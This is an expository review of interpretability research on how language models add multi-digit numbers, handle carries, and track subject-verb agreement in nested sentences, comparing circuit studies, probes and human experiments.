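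Accuracy can also fall sharply within a family, so similar circuits do not guarantee similar accuracy. Accuracy on equal-length problems fell from 94 per cent at 2+2 to 22 per cent at 8+8. Sun's plot puts 8+1 and 8+2 problems in the same family, though his text puts them in different ones. The model's accuracy was 69 per cent on 8+1 problems and 43 per cent on 8+2 problems.

Sun argues that within a family the errors simply compound, because longer sums repeat the same small steps. He fitted the curve

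$$y = b - c\,(0.95)^{ax}$$

to the accuracy $y$ on equal-length problems, where $x$ is the total number of digits and 0.95 is the accuracy on 1+1 problems. It fits very closely ($R^2$ above 0.99), but it has three adjustable constants. If each step had the same chance of error, every extra pair of digits would remove about the same share of the remaining accuracy. In fact, going from 2+2 to 3+3 removed 6 per cent of it, and going from 7+7 to 8+8 removed more than half. Either the individual steps become less reliable in longer sums or something other than repeated steps is failing.

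The studies therefore show that circuits and accuracy are correlated, but not that differences in circuits cause differences in accuracy. Both change with the lengths of the numbers, and Sun and colleagues chose their three groups after looking at the accuracy results. To test for a cause, researchers could train the model to use more similar circuits for 2+6 and 6+2 and see whether the gap in accuracy closes. Sun and colleagues propose this kind of training but do not try it.

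### One algorithm with several circuits

Sun concedes that soft circuits do not show whether two circuits with different edges carry out the same algorithm. He considers this a feature of his framework because, he argues, a simpler model without duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. That is a reason to prefer a model with one circuit, but it does not show that a model with several circuits uses several algorithms.

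Ordinary column addition could produce families like these, though it would not explain the errors. In a 7+7 problem, each digit of the answer requires adding two digits. Unless there is a carry, the first five digits of the answer to a 7+2 problem are those of the first number, and in a 2+7 problem they are those of the second. The score adds up the effects on all the answer's tokens, so edges that copy from the first number should rank high for 7+2, and edges that copy from the second should for 2+7. The same algorithm would then give different soft circuits, and 2+2 would resemble 8+8.

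Patching could also miss a component that all the types share. In both studies, the two problems in each pair had numbers of the same lengths. A component that only tracks those lengths would produce nearly the same output for both problems, so swapping its output would change little. It would score near zero even if the model needed it to line up the digits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether differences between circuits lead to differences in function. In their own experiment, they studied a copying task in five Pythia models and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, with larger ones for rare words, but edges found for one set of words also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They also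 trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect a difference in function in those models. For addition, the equivalent test would be to run the 7+7 circuit on 2+7 problems and the 2+7 circuit on 7+7 problems.

Some of the variation between circuits may be noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new samples from the same dataset, repeated the search on each, and got substantially different circuits. Sun's addition study does not report how strongly two samples of one type correlate, so there is no baseline for judging a correlation of 0.6. The results also depend on the method. For the same example, Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between component scores from EAP-IG and another attribution method. Noise is unlikely to explain why the types are arranged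 so neatly by difference in length, but another method might group them differently.

In a different experiment, Sun did compare samples of one dataset. He split a set of statements about sports, such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", into five random parts and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether each statement was plausible. Accuracy and the correlation between the parts rose when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Sun notes that, because the parts were random, this measures the variance of the soft circuits, not a change between types of problem.

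### When the circuit should change

In some tasks, a model ought to use different circuits for different inputs. Sun tested this with Boolean expressions, which combine the values True and False using "not", "and" and "or". He gave them to phi-1.5, a small language model, and grouped them by length (one to nine words), depth of nested brackets (zero to six) and the operators they contained. He then compared the soft circuits for expressions with and without brackets.

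If "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the value, so "not (True)" means the same as "not True". The circuits for the two forms nevertheless differed significantly, and adding brackets also made the model change its answers and lowered its accuracy by 40 per cent.

When an expression contains "and", brackets can change its value. For example, "not True and False" is false, because "not" applies only to "True", while "not (True and False)" is true. The circuits again differed significantly, but now brackets had little effect on accuracy, and the model was more consistent. The same was true when the expressions also contained "or". Sun concludes that stability is desirable only where the task requires the same procedure.

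Sun grouped the expressions by whether they had brackets, not by whether the brackets changed the value. Many brackets in mixed expressions are redundant, as in "(not True) and False". A model that reacted only to the bracket symbols would also have different circuits for the two groups, so the experiment does not show that the circuit changes because brackets can affect the value. Sun also does not report how the circuit changes from one depth to the next, so the result is more about the presence of brackets than about increasing difficulty.

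### Models with other ways of reading numbers

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all 64 types on another model. The closest evidence is in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond to one digit position in three-digit sums without carries. They studied two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, all of which read a three-digit number as one token and must produce the whole answer as one token.

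They found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When they patched the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of problems for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Each extra digit, up to three, should therefore make these models use another group of neurons in the same pass through the layers, which would be growth.

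Gemma 2 reads and writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B as it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer. They found many neurons that responded to the hundreds digit and none that responded to the units digit. A smaller group, in a few layers, responded to the tens digit and may check for a carry. The model leaves the later digits for later passes. If Gemma 2 2B works the same way, a longer sum needs more passes but not more work in each one. That would be reuse, which fits the family that runs from 2+2 to 8+8.

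The model still has to match digits with the same place value, and even much larger models make mistakes with this. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from 2025 pairs of equally long numbers to add, with up to 100 digits each. All of the models became less accurate on long numbers, except one that could run code. Many wrong answers matched the result of shifting one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, for example, a shift of one place gives 5679006 instead of 679011. In these wrong answers, the shift was usually one digit for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and three for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1.

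Bie and colleagues connect these shifts to the way each model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining one or two digits in a shorter last group. It was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so an extra digit could raise its accuracy.

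## Longer carries and more numbers to add

A model that lines up its digits correctly can still get a sum wrong, because a carry from one column can change the next. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so the tens receive a carry of 1. That raises the tens from 9 to 10, which sends a carry to the hundreds, and the answer is 402. People adding on paper work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. Language models write the answer from left to right, so a model that produces one digit at a time has to choose between 3 and 4 for the hundreds before it writes the tens or units.

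A carry that passes through a column like this is called a cascading carry. When adding two numbers, a carry can only pass through columns whose digits add up to 9, but it can pass through any number of these in a row. In 55555 + 44446, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on the units. Adding more numbers creates a different difficulty, although the rule of addition stays the same in both cases. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so a column's total can be further from the next ten and still reach it because of a carry from the right.

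### Looking one digit ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) investigated how far ahead models look. The first version, from February 2025, covers Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers gave each model sums of three-digit numbers and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each digit of the answer from the model's activations just before it began to write the answer.

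In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit per token, the probes predicted the first digit accurately and the second less accurately. Their accuracy on the last digit was less than 24 per cent at every layer, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, the probes could predict all three digits.

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models look only at the next column. Suppose that a model is adding $k$ numbers and that the digits in the next column add up to $t$. The largest possible carry is $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The model then chooses its carry from two options:

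$$c \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}.$$

The first option applies if no carry arrives from further right, and the second applies if the largest possible carry arrives. If the two options differ, the model picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones, so they carry 1 into the hundreds either way. This gives a first digit of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the actual sum, 440.

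In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry a 1 into the hundreds only if the ones digits carry. The model has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4, so it has an even chance of getting the first digit of 402 right.

In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry from the ones column can be at most 3. The tens column therefore totals between 28 and 31, so it carries either 2 or 3 into the hundreds. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the model guesses between 8 and 9 for the hundreds digit of the answer. The correct digit is 9, because the sum is 901.

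### Columns that add up to nine

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. In a later version of the paper, they replaced Gemma-7B with two Gemma 2 models. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

| Tens add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
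|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 8 or less | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 10 or more | No | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

The errors fall in the last two rows, as the rule predicts, but the models do much better there than a coin toss would. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to add a carry in uncertain cases, which would help it in the fourth row and hurt it in the fifth.

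The last two sets provide a simple check on the rule because they differ only in their units digits. A model that ignored the units would add a carry equally often in both sets, and every carry that was right in one would be wrong in the other, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent. The actual sums are 148 for Mistral-7B, 167 for Gemma-7B, 143 for Gemma 2 2B and 174 for Gemma 2 9B, which are too far above 100 to be explained by sampling error with samples of 100. All four models must be using some information from the units, even though a probe can rarely read the exact digit.

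The later version of Baeumel and colleagues' paper gives direct evidence for the one-digit part of the rule. They took the tens neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* describes in Gemma 2 9B and patched their activations from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they do not. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The neurons pass on a carry from the tens to the hundreds, but this test does not show how information from the units arrives.

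### Two simplifications that cancel out

Baeumel and colleagues also used the rule to predict overall accuracy. Two digits have 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18. The rule gives a definite answer for 18 of them and has an even chance of being right on the other, so the predicted accuracy is (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4 per cent. Four digits have 37 possible totals, and the rule has only an even chance on nine of them, which lowers the predicted accuracy to 87.8 per cent.

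This calculation treats all totals as equally likely, but random digits produce some totals more often than others. Only one of the 100 possible pairs of digits adds up to 0, while ten add up to 9, so the rule guesses 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. With four numbers, it guesses when the total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The corrected predictions are 95 per cent for two numbers and 85 per cent for four.

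| First digit correct (%) | Two numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, all totals equally likely | 97.4 | 87.8 |
| Rule, random digits | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-7B, no example in the prompt | 97.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-7B, one example | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| Mistral-7B, no example | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B, one example | 97.5 | 81.4 |

For two numbers, the corrected prediction no longer fits closely. Gemma-7B beats it with or without an example, and Mistral-7B beats it with one. The original prediction looked accurate because two of its simplifications nearly cancel out. It assumes that columns of nine are about half as common as they are, and that they are harder for these models than they are. Mistral-7B, for instance, gets about 74 per cent of them right, and 90 per cent plus a tenth of 74 per cent is again 97.4 per cent.

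For four numbers, the measured accuracies lie on both sides of 85 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on what models can do, but a model that used only one column of lookahead could still beat it by always outputting the more likely digit. If four tens digits add up to 29, for example, any carry from the units brings the total to at least 30, and four random digits produce a carry 93 per cent of the time. Such a model would get about 95 per cent of first digits right.

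The decline from two numbers to four remains after the correction, but it concerns only the first digit. Without an example, Mistral-7B got the whole answer right for 93 per cent of sums of two numbers but 42 per cent of sums of four, and most of that drop comes from later digits.

### A blurred estimate of the carry

A more recent study suggests how the units could matter without the model knowing them exactly. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates everything to the right of the current column as one continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the total of the column $j$ places to the right, then

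$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. But if the model's estimate is slightly too low, say 0.98, it rounds down to 0 and the answer starts with 3 instead of 4.

Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate contains random noise. Errors should then be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. The model's off-by-one errors followed this pattern. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the fitted curve explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate ($R^2 = 0.80$).

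They also tested whether the estimate affects the output by shifting the model's last-layer activations along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. This changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller shift was enough when the model had already made an error near the boundary.

The same idea applies to the five sets of sums. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and random units, a model should get the first digit right in about 69 per cent of sums where the tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, and in about 76 per cent where the tens add up to 9 and the units don't. In each of the other three sets, it should be right about 98 per cent of the time or more. The four models scored between 68 and 94 per cent on the first set, between 71 and 86 on the second, and at least 96 on the rest. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model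 and longer sums. But it accounts for the models doing better than chance in both difficult sets, which the one-digit rule cannot explain.

The wrong answers also suggest that the model estimates the overall size of the sum. When it wrongly started the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with a 3, it tended to write 391, not 301. When it wrongly started the answer to 256 + 142 (398) with a 4, it tended to write 400.

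The two accounts make different predictions for 163 + 240, where the tens add up to 10. The carry is certain under the one-digit rule, but under the noisy estimate $\Phi$ is 1.03, so the model should get the first digit wrong about a quarter of the time. Changing 240 to 249 raises $\Phi$ to 1.12, and the error should almost disappear. Comparing many such pairs would show which account better describes a model.

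### Approximate size and exact last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related division of labour in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other works like a lookup table for the last digits, and finds that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

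Neither path has to calculate a carry as a separate step. The carry from 6 + 9 is already part of the approximate size, and the exact last digit corrects the remaining error. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the right answer. In a longer sum, the last digit gives no information about the first, so the model has to get the first digit from its estimate or from similar lookups for the columns in between.

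*a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another kind of parallel calculation. For 6 + 8, the model computes the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 at the same time, and together these help to represent 14. The remainders are exact but contain no information about size, so they are not enough by themselves to determine whether there is a carry.

### A bag of heuristics

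Llama-3-8B got the first digit right in at least 99 per cent of sums in each of the five sets above, including those with cascading carries. Its whole answer is one token, so it avoids the problem of writing from left to right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching on Llama-3-8B and three other models to find the components that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. All the numbers and answers were single tokens.

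In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do this. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind.

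In 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest, though no single neuron identifies the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, as distinct from a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums. The model has no method more exact than these heuristics, so they are its main method rather than a fallback.

The answers in these experiments are single tokens, so the experiments do not show what happens when a carry crosses from one token to the next. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with six-digit sums, which Llama 3 represents as two three-digit tokens. They compared sums without carries, sums where the hundreds produce a carry into the first token, and sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens cascades through hundreds that add up to 9. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the thousands digit was 79, 67 and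 48 per cent, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy also dropped sharply on cascading carries. The smaller model can therefore handle a cascade inside one token but has trouble with one that crosses into another token.

These sets do not include hundreds digits that add up to 9 without a carry from the tens, so they cannot show whether the larger model ignores the tens or tends not to carry in uncertain cases.

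### Small models that learn the whole cascade

The transformer design does not cause the limit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add five-digit numbers. It reached 99 per cent accuracy but failed on long cascades of carries. For example, it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, on numbers with up to 13 digits. The researchers derived a method from the models' activations that works from left to right and is always correct. It labels each column with one of three values. The label is 1 if the digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. (The units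 column has nothing to its right, so there a 9 also gets 0.) Labels then combine by the rule

$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Y$ belongs to the column on the right. In 147 + 255, the tens get U and the units get 1. Combining them gives 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In a longer sum, the model can repeat this step until no U remains.

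Quirke and colleagues found the parts needed for this method in all 27 accurate models that could add. In four models they studied more closely, when they patched only the carry that decided a digit, that digit changed and no others did. To test whether the parts they had found were enough, they kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model and replaced the rest with their average activations. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 instead.

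Models for longer numbers had the same basic circuit, with more backup components delivering the carry. But the researchers trained each model on only one length, so this does not show how a single model would adapt to longer sums. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in other small two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds digits in the same column, and the second handles carries.

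Training data and depth both helped these models succeed. In random ten-digit sums, the longest cascades appear about three times in 10,000. Quirke and colleagues therefore altered 60 per cent of the training sums to include more cascades and other rare cases. Adding cascades alone did not lower the loss, and neither did adding attention heads to a single layer. The smallest model that clearly improved had two layers with three heads each.

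Ordinary text probably contains too few long carry cascades to teach a model an exact method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) likewise argues that the training data of large pretrained models never required them to learn systematic carrying. It also reports that a small model, trained to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer, learned to store the carry explicitly at the space, before writing the digit.

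### A limited method, not an outvoted one

A pretrained model might still contain an exact method for carrying that the estimate overrides. If so, researchers could improve its answers by amplifying the components that implement the exact method, as they have done for closing brackets in code. The best evidence on this comes from Wen and colleagues, who used probes to correct Qwen3-4B as it wrote. One probe read the total of the current column and another read the carry potential. If the model's digit differed from the one these two readings implied, the researchers replaced it with the implied digit.

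This corrected 44 per cent of the wrong digits but made 6 per cent of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 86.3 to 87.3 per cent. A version that left the digit alone when the carry was close to a boundary corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and raised accuracy to 89.6 per cent. Replacing the probe's reading of the carry with the true carry gave an accuracy of 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column total gave 90.5 per cent. The main weakness is therefore the carry rather than the addition within a column.

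Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often has the right information and fails to use it. That is true of some errors, but their probes were trained on the correct answers, so they may have learned to correct for systematic errors such as carrying too often. If the model had computed an exact carry that other signals overrode, a probe should recover the correct digit for most of the errors, but theirs did so for fewer than half. The probes seem instead to read the same imprecise estimate that the model uses, slightly more accurately than the model does.

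The evidence therefore favours the view that models reuse a limited method on harder sums. A model that estimates carries does well on most sums of two numbers, because few of them are close to a boundary. With longer cascades or more numbers to add, more sums are close to a boundary, so the same method fails more often. Gemma 2 2B uses different families of circuits for numbers of different lengths, but those circuits could all rely on the same kind of estimate.

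The evidence for reuse comes mostly from errors and probes. Baeumel and colleagues tested the tens neurons only on sums of two numbers, with carries that came directly from the next column. Patching the same neurons in sums of four numbers, and in sums with cascading carries, would show whether they still serve the same function when the model gets the answer wrong.

The accuracies of Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B are now mainly of historical interest, as these models date from 2023 and 2024. But the weakness persisted in Qwen3-4B, from 2025, which makes most of its errors near the boundaries. The tests by Bie and colleagues do not show whether the leading models of 2025 estimate carries in the same way.

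## Deeper nesting in sentences

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A language model has to choose the right form even when many words can come between the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural, but the noun nearest the verb is singular. A noun like "cabinet", whose number differs from the subject's, is called an attractor, and both people and models sometimes match the verb to it by mistake.

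A whole clause can also come between a subject and its verb, and that clause can have another clause between its own subject and verb. Linguists call this centre embedding.

| Depth | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The cats sleep. |
| 1 | The cats that the dog chases sleep. |
| 2 | The cats that the dog that the boys see chases sleep. |
| 3 | The cats that the dog that the boys that the girl likes see chases sleep. |

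The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, just as the last bracket opened in a line of code is the first to close. At depth three, a reader who has just reached "girl" still expects four verbs, which must be singular, plural, singular and plural, in that order. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that training on centre-embedded sentences leads a language model to prefer grammatical rules based on structure, because these sentences require it to track several subjects at once.

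### Two units out of 1,300

The clearest case of an agreement mechanism running out of room comes from an older kind of model. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and has no attention heads with which to look back. Whatever it needs later must stay in a fixed set of units, which it updates at every word. In the LSTM (long short-term memory) design, each unit has a memory cell whose content $C_t$ after word $t$ is

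$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content the cell keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ the cell adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell keeps its content no matter how many words it processes.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English LSTM with 1,300 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. When an attractor was present, zeroing a unit consistently brought accuracy down to around chance for only two units. One carries the subject's number when it is singular, and the other when it is plural. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than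 10 per cent.

| Sentence so far | Intact network (%) | Without the singular unit (%) | Without the plural unit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

With either unit silenced, the model still handled sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject, because other units also encode grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units, which update to match the number of each new noun. Silencing all ten significantly reduced accuracy on these easy sentences.

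The two long-range units do not switch in this way, apparently because of another unit that tracks the sentence's structure. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb, then drops abruptly. While it is active, its unusually strong connections push the long-range units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep storing the subject's number.

When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always still held the correct grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units outweighed them, but did not test this. If so, an attractor changes how much weight each of the two mechanisms gets, and the network falls back on the heuristic of matching the verb to the latest noun.

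### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) predicted that such a small mechanism could not hold the grammatical number of two subjects at once. One of its examples is "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". The problem is easiest to see when "tree" is changed to "trees". The table shows what each set of units should hold after each step.

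| Latest word | Long-range units | Short-range units | Verb needed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural | plural | |
| that the | plural | plural | |
| father | plural | singular | |
| under the | plural | singular | |
| trees | plural | plural | watches (singular) |
| watches | plural | singular | know (plural) |

After "trees", the network needs the number of "father", but neither set of units holds it. The long-range units still store the number of "boys", whose verb comes later, and the short-range units now store the number of "trees". Both favour "watch", which is wrong. The network should then get the next verb, "know", right, although seven words separate it from "boys", because the long-range units have kept the number of "boys" throughout.

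If the noun is "tree", the short-range units hold the singular, which happens to be right, so the two signals conflict. Without "under the trees", the short-range units still hold the number of "father" when its verb is due.

The researchers tested the prediction on an Italian LSTM, and trained 19 more networks with different random initializations to check that the mechanism was not specific to one network. In the main network, a single unit encoded both singular and plural. Silencing it reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Silencing two units reduced accuracy on these sentences to chance, averaged over all 20 networks.

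The tests varied whether the second subject came before or after the first subject's verb, and whether three extra words separated the second subject from its own verb. These were the results for the second subject's verb when one subject was singular and the other plural.

| Sentence type | Example (translated) | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, short | The son says that the boys love | Almost none |
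| In sequence, long | The son says that the friends next to the boy know | Almost none |
| Nested, short | The son that the boys observe | Many, but fewer than half |
| Nested, long | The son that the girls next to the father love | More than half |

In the long nested sentences, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. Distance does not explain this error, because in the long sequential sentences the network could carry the second subject's number across three words once the first subject had its verb. Recordings from the main number unit showed that it held the outer subject's number from start to finish. The second most important unit did the same, less reliably, so there was no spare unit for the inner subject's number, and the circuit did not grow to store it.

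The recordings and the errors fit the prediction well, but the silencing experiments used only sentences with one subject still to be matched with its verb. A more direct test would silence the number unit just before the inner verb. This should reduce errors in the version with "tree", where the short-range units hold the right number.

### Sixty-one students and the same sentences

The same paper reports an experiment with 61 Italian-speaking students. They read sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The researchers counted how often the students missed a verb that was singular when it should have been plural, or the reverse.

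Like the network, the students made few errors on sequential sentences. On nested ones, a difference in grammatical number between the subjects increased errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. On the long nested sentences, the network did worse than chance and the students did slightly better than chance (p = 0.028). Adding three words before the inner verb had strengthened the effect of the number difference in the network, but did not significantly strengthen it in the students. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people and the network may differ in how many long dependencies they can hold, with people able to hold two but not three.

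### Early results from transformers

A transformer keeps the vectors for "boys" and "father" at their own tokens, where attention can read either one, so it has no comparable store to fill up. If it makes the same error, it is more likely to have retrieved the wrong noun's number than to have lost the information.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in several sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, singular or plural, and measured how much the relative odds of the two verb forms changed. When the verb directly followed its subject, even inside a relative clause, the effects grew towards the last layers. When anything separated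 the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

"Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models" concludes that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for those separated by other words. The third model, XLNet, which was trained to predict words in many different orders, showed a single pattern.

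The two patterns could also come from one mechanism. If the subject comes right before the verb, the model predicts the verb at the subject's own token, where the last layers can use its number directly. Otherwise an attention head must first move the number to the token where the model predicts the verb, so neurons that record it at the subject's token can matter only in earlier layers. The most influential neurons overlapped more between sentence types with similar structures, which suggests partly shared circuits. None of the sentences had more than one relative clause, and none combined an inner subject with an attractor before its verb.

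Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested that harder combination in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). Four GPT-2 models were almost perfect on the inner verb of sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". When a phrase such as "near the cabinets" was added after "man", they did worse than chance, but only if the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. When the inner subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular, GPT-2 stayed above chance. The English LSTM failed in both cases.

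A general preference for plural verbs may explain the difference. Finlayson and colleagues had found that GPT-2 favoured the correct verb form more strongly for plural subjects in every type of sentence, perhaps because the plural is the basic form of an English verb. Two RoBERTa models, which use the words on both sides of a gap, failed in both cases, so the preference does not explain every transformer's errors.

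### Two examples are enough

Lampinen (2024) argues in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that these comparisons put the models at a disadvantage. The students did 40 practice trials at the start of each session and learned after every sentence whether they were right, while the transformers received neither instructions nor examples. A model trained to continue all kinds of internet text, including badly written text, may not treat the sentence as a test of grammar.

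Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Without examples, it too was worse than chance in two difficult conditions. When given two correct sentences with short nested clauses, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", it made fewer errors than the students in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate was below 10 per cent in every condition, although the prompt contained at most two long nested sentences, and those came from easier conditions. A version with 7 billion parameters also outperformed the students.

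Eight examples without nested clauses helped nearly as much, so the examples seem to have worked more by signalling that correct grammar was expected than by teaching the model a new structure. The model could already retrieve the inner subject's number, and the context affected whether it used that number.

Lampinen also tested harder sentences. Adding two more plural phrases just before the inner verb raised Chinchilla's error rate modestly, to no more than 20 per cent. Adding another plural subject at the beginning, which created another level of nesting, raised it more, though the model still made fewer errors than the students had on the shallower sentences. This pattern suggests that subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared interfere more than nearby nouns do, which a rule of matching the verb to the latest noun would not predict.

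The students' advantage also looks less secure in Lampinen's reanalysis, where they were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after practice. Only 55 students completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest type five times, so their apparent improvement over those trials could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The students also read Italian and had until the end of the sentence to respond, while the models had to choose an English verb immediately.

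Even similar error rates would not show that models and people process sentences in a similar way. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared the predictions of several transformers with human reading times at the inner verb, using the outer subject as the attractor. Most models showed the main effect of attraction, but they also predicted many effects that neither the experiments nor theory supported.

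### One attention head for several structures

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched for the subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer transformer, using sentences like "The key to the cabinet is". Most of the signal passes through 18 neurons and one attention head. The neurons detect the subject's number and help produce the verb form, and the head carries the number between them along a single direction. The researchers report that the same circuit works for sentences with no attractor, sentences with relative clauses, and examples from Wikipedia.

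This is good evidence of reuse across structures. It does not extend to the sentences GPT-2 failed on, because the relative clauses in the tests served only as distractions between a subject and its verb.

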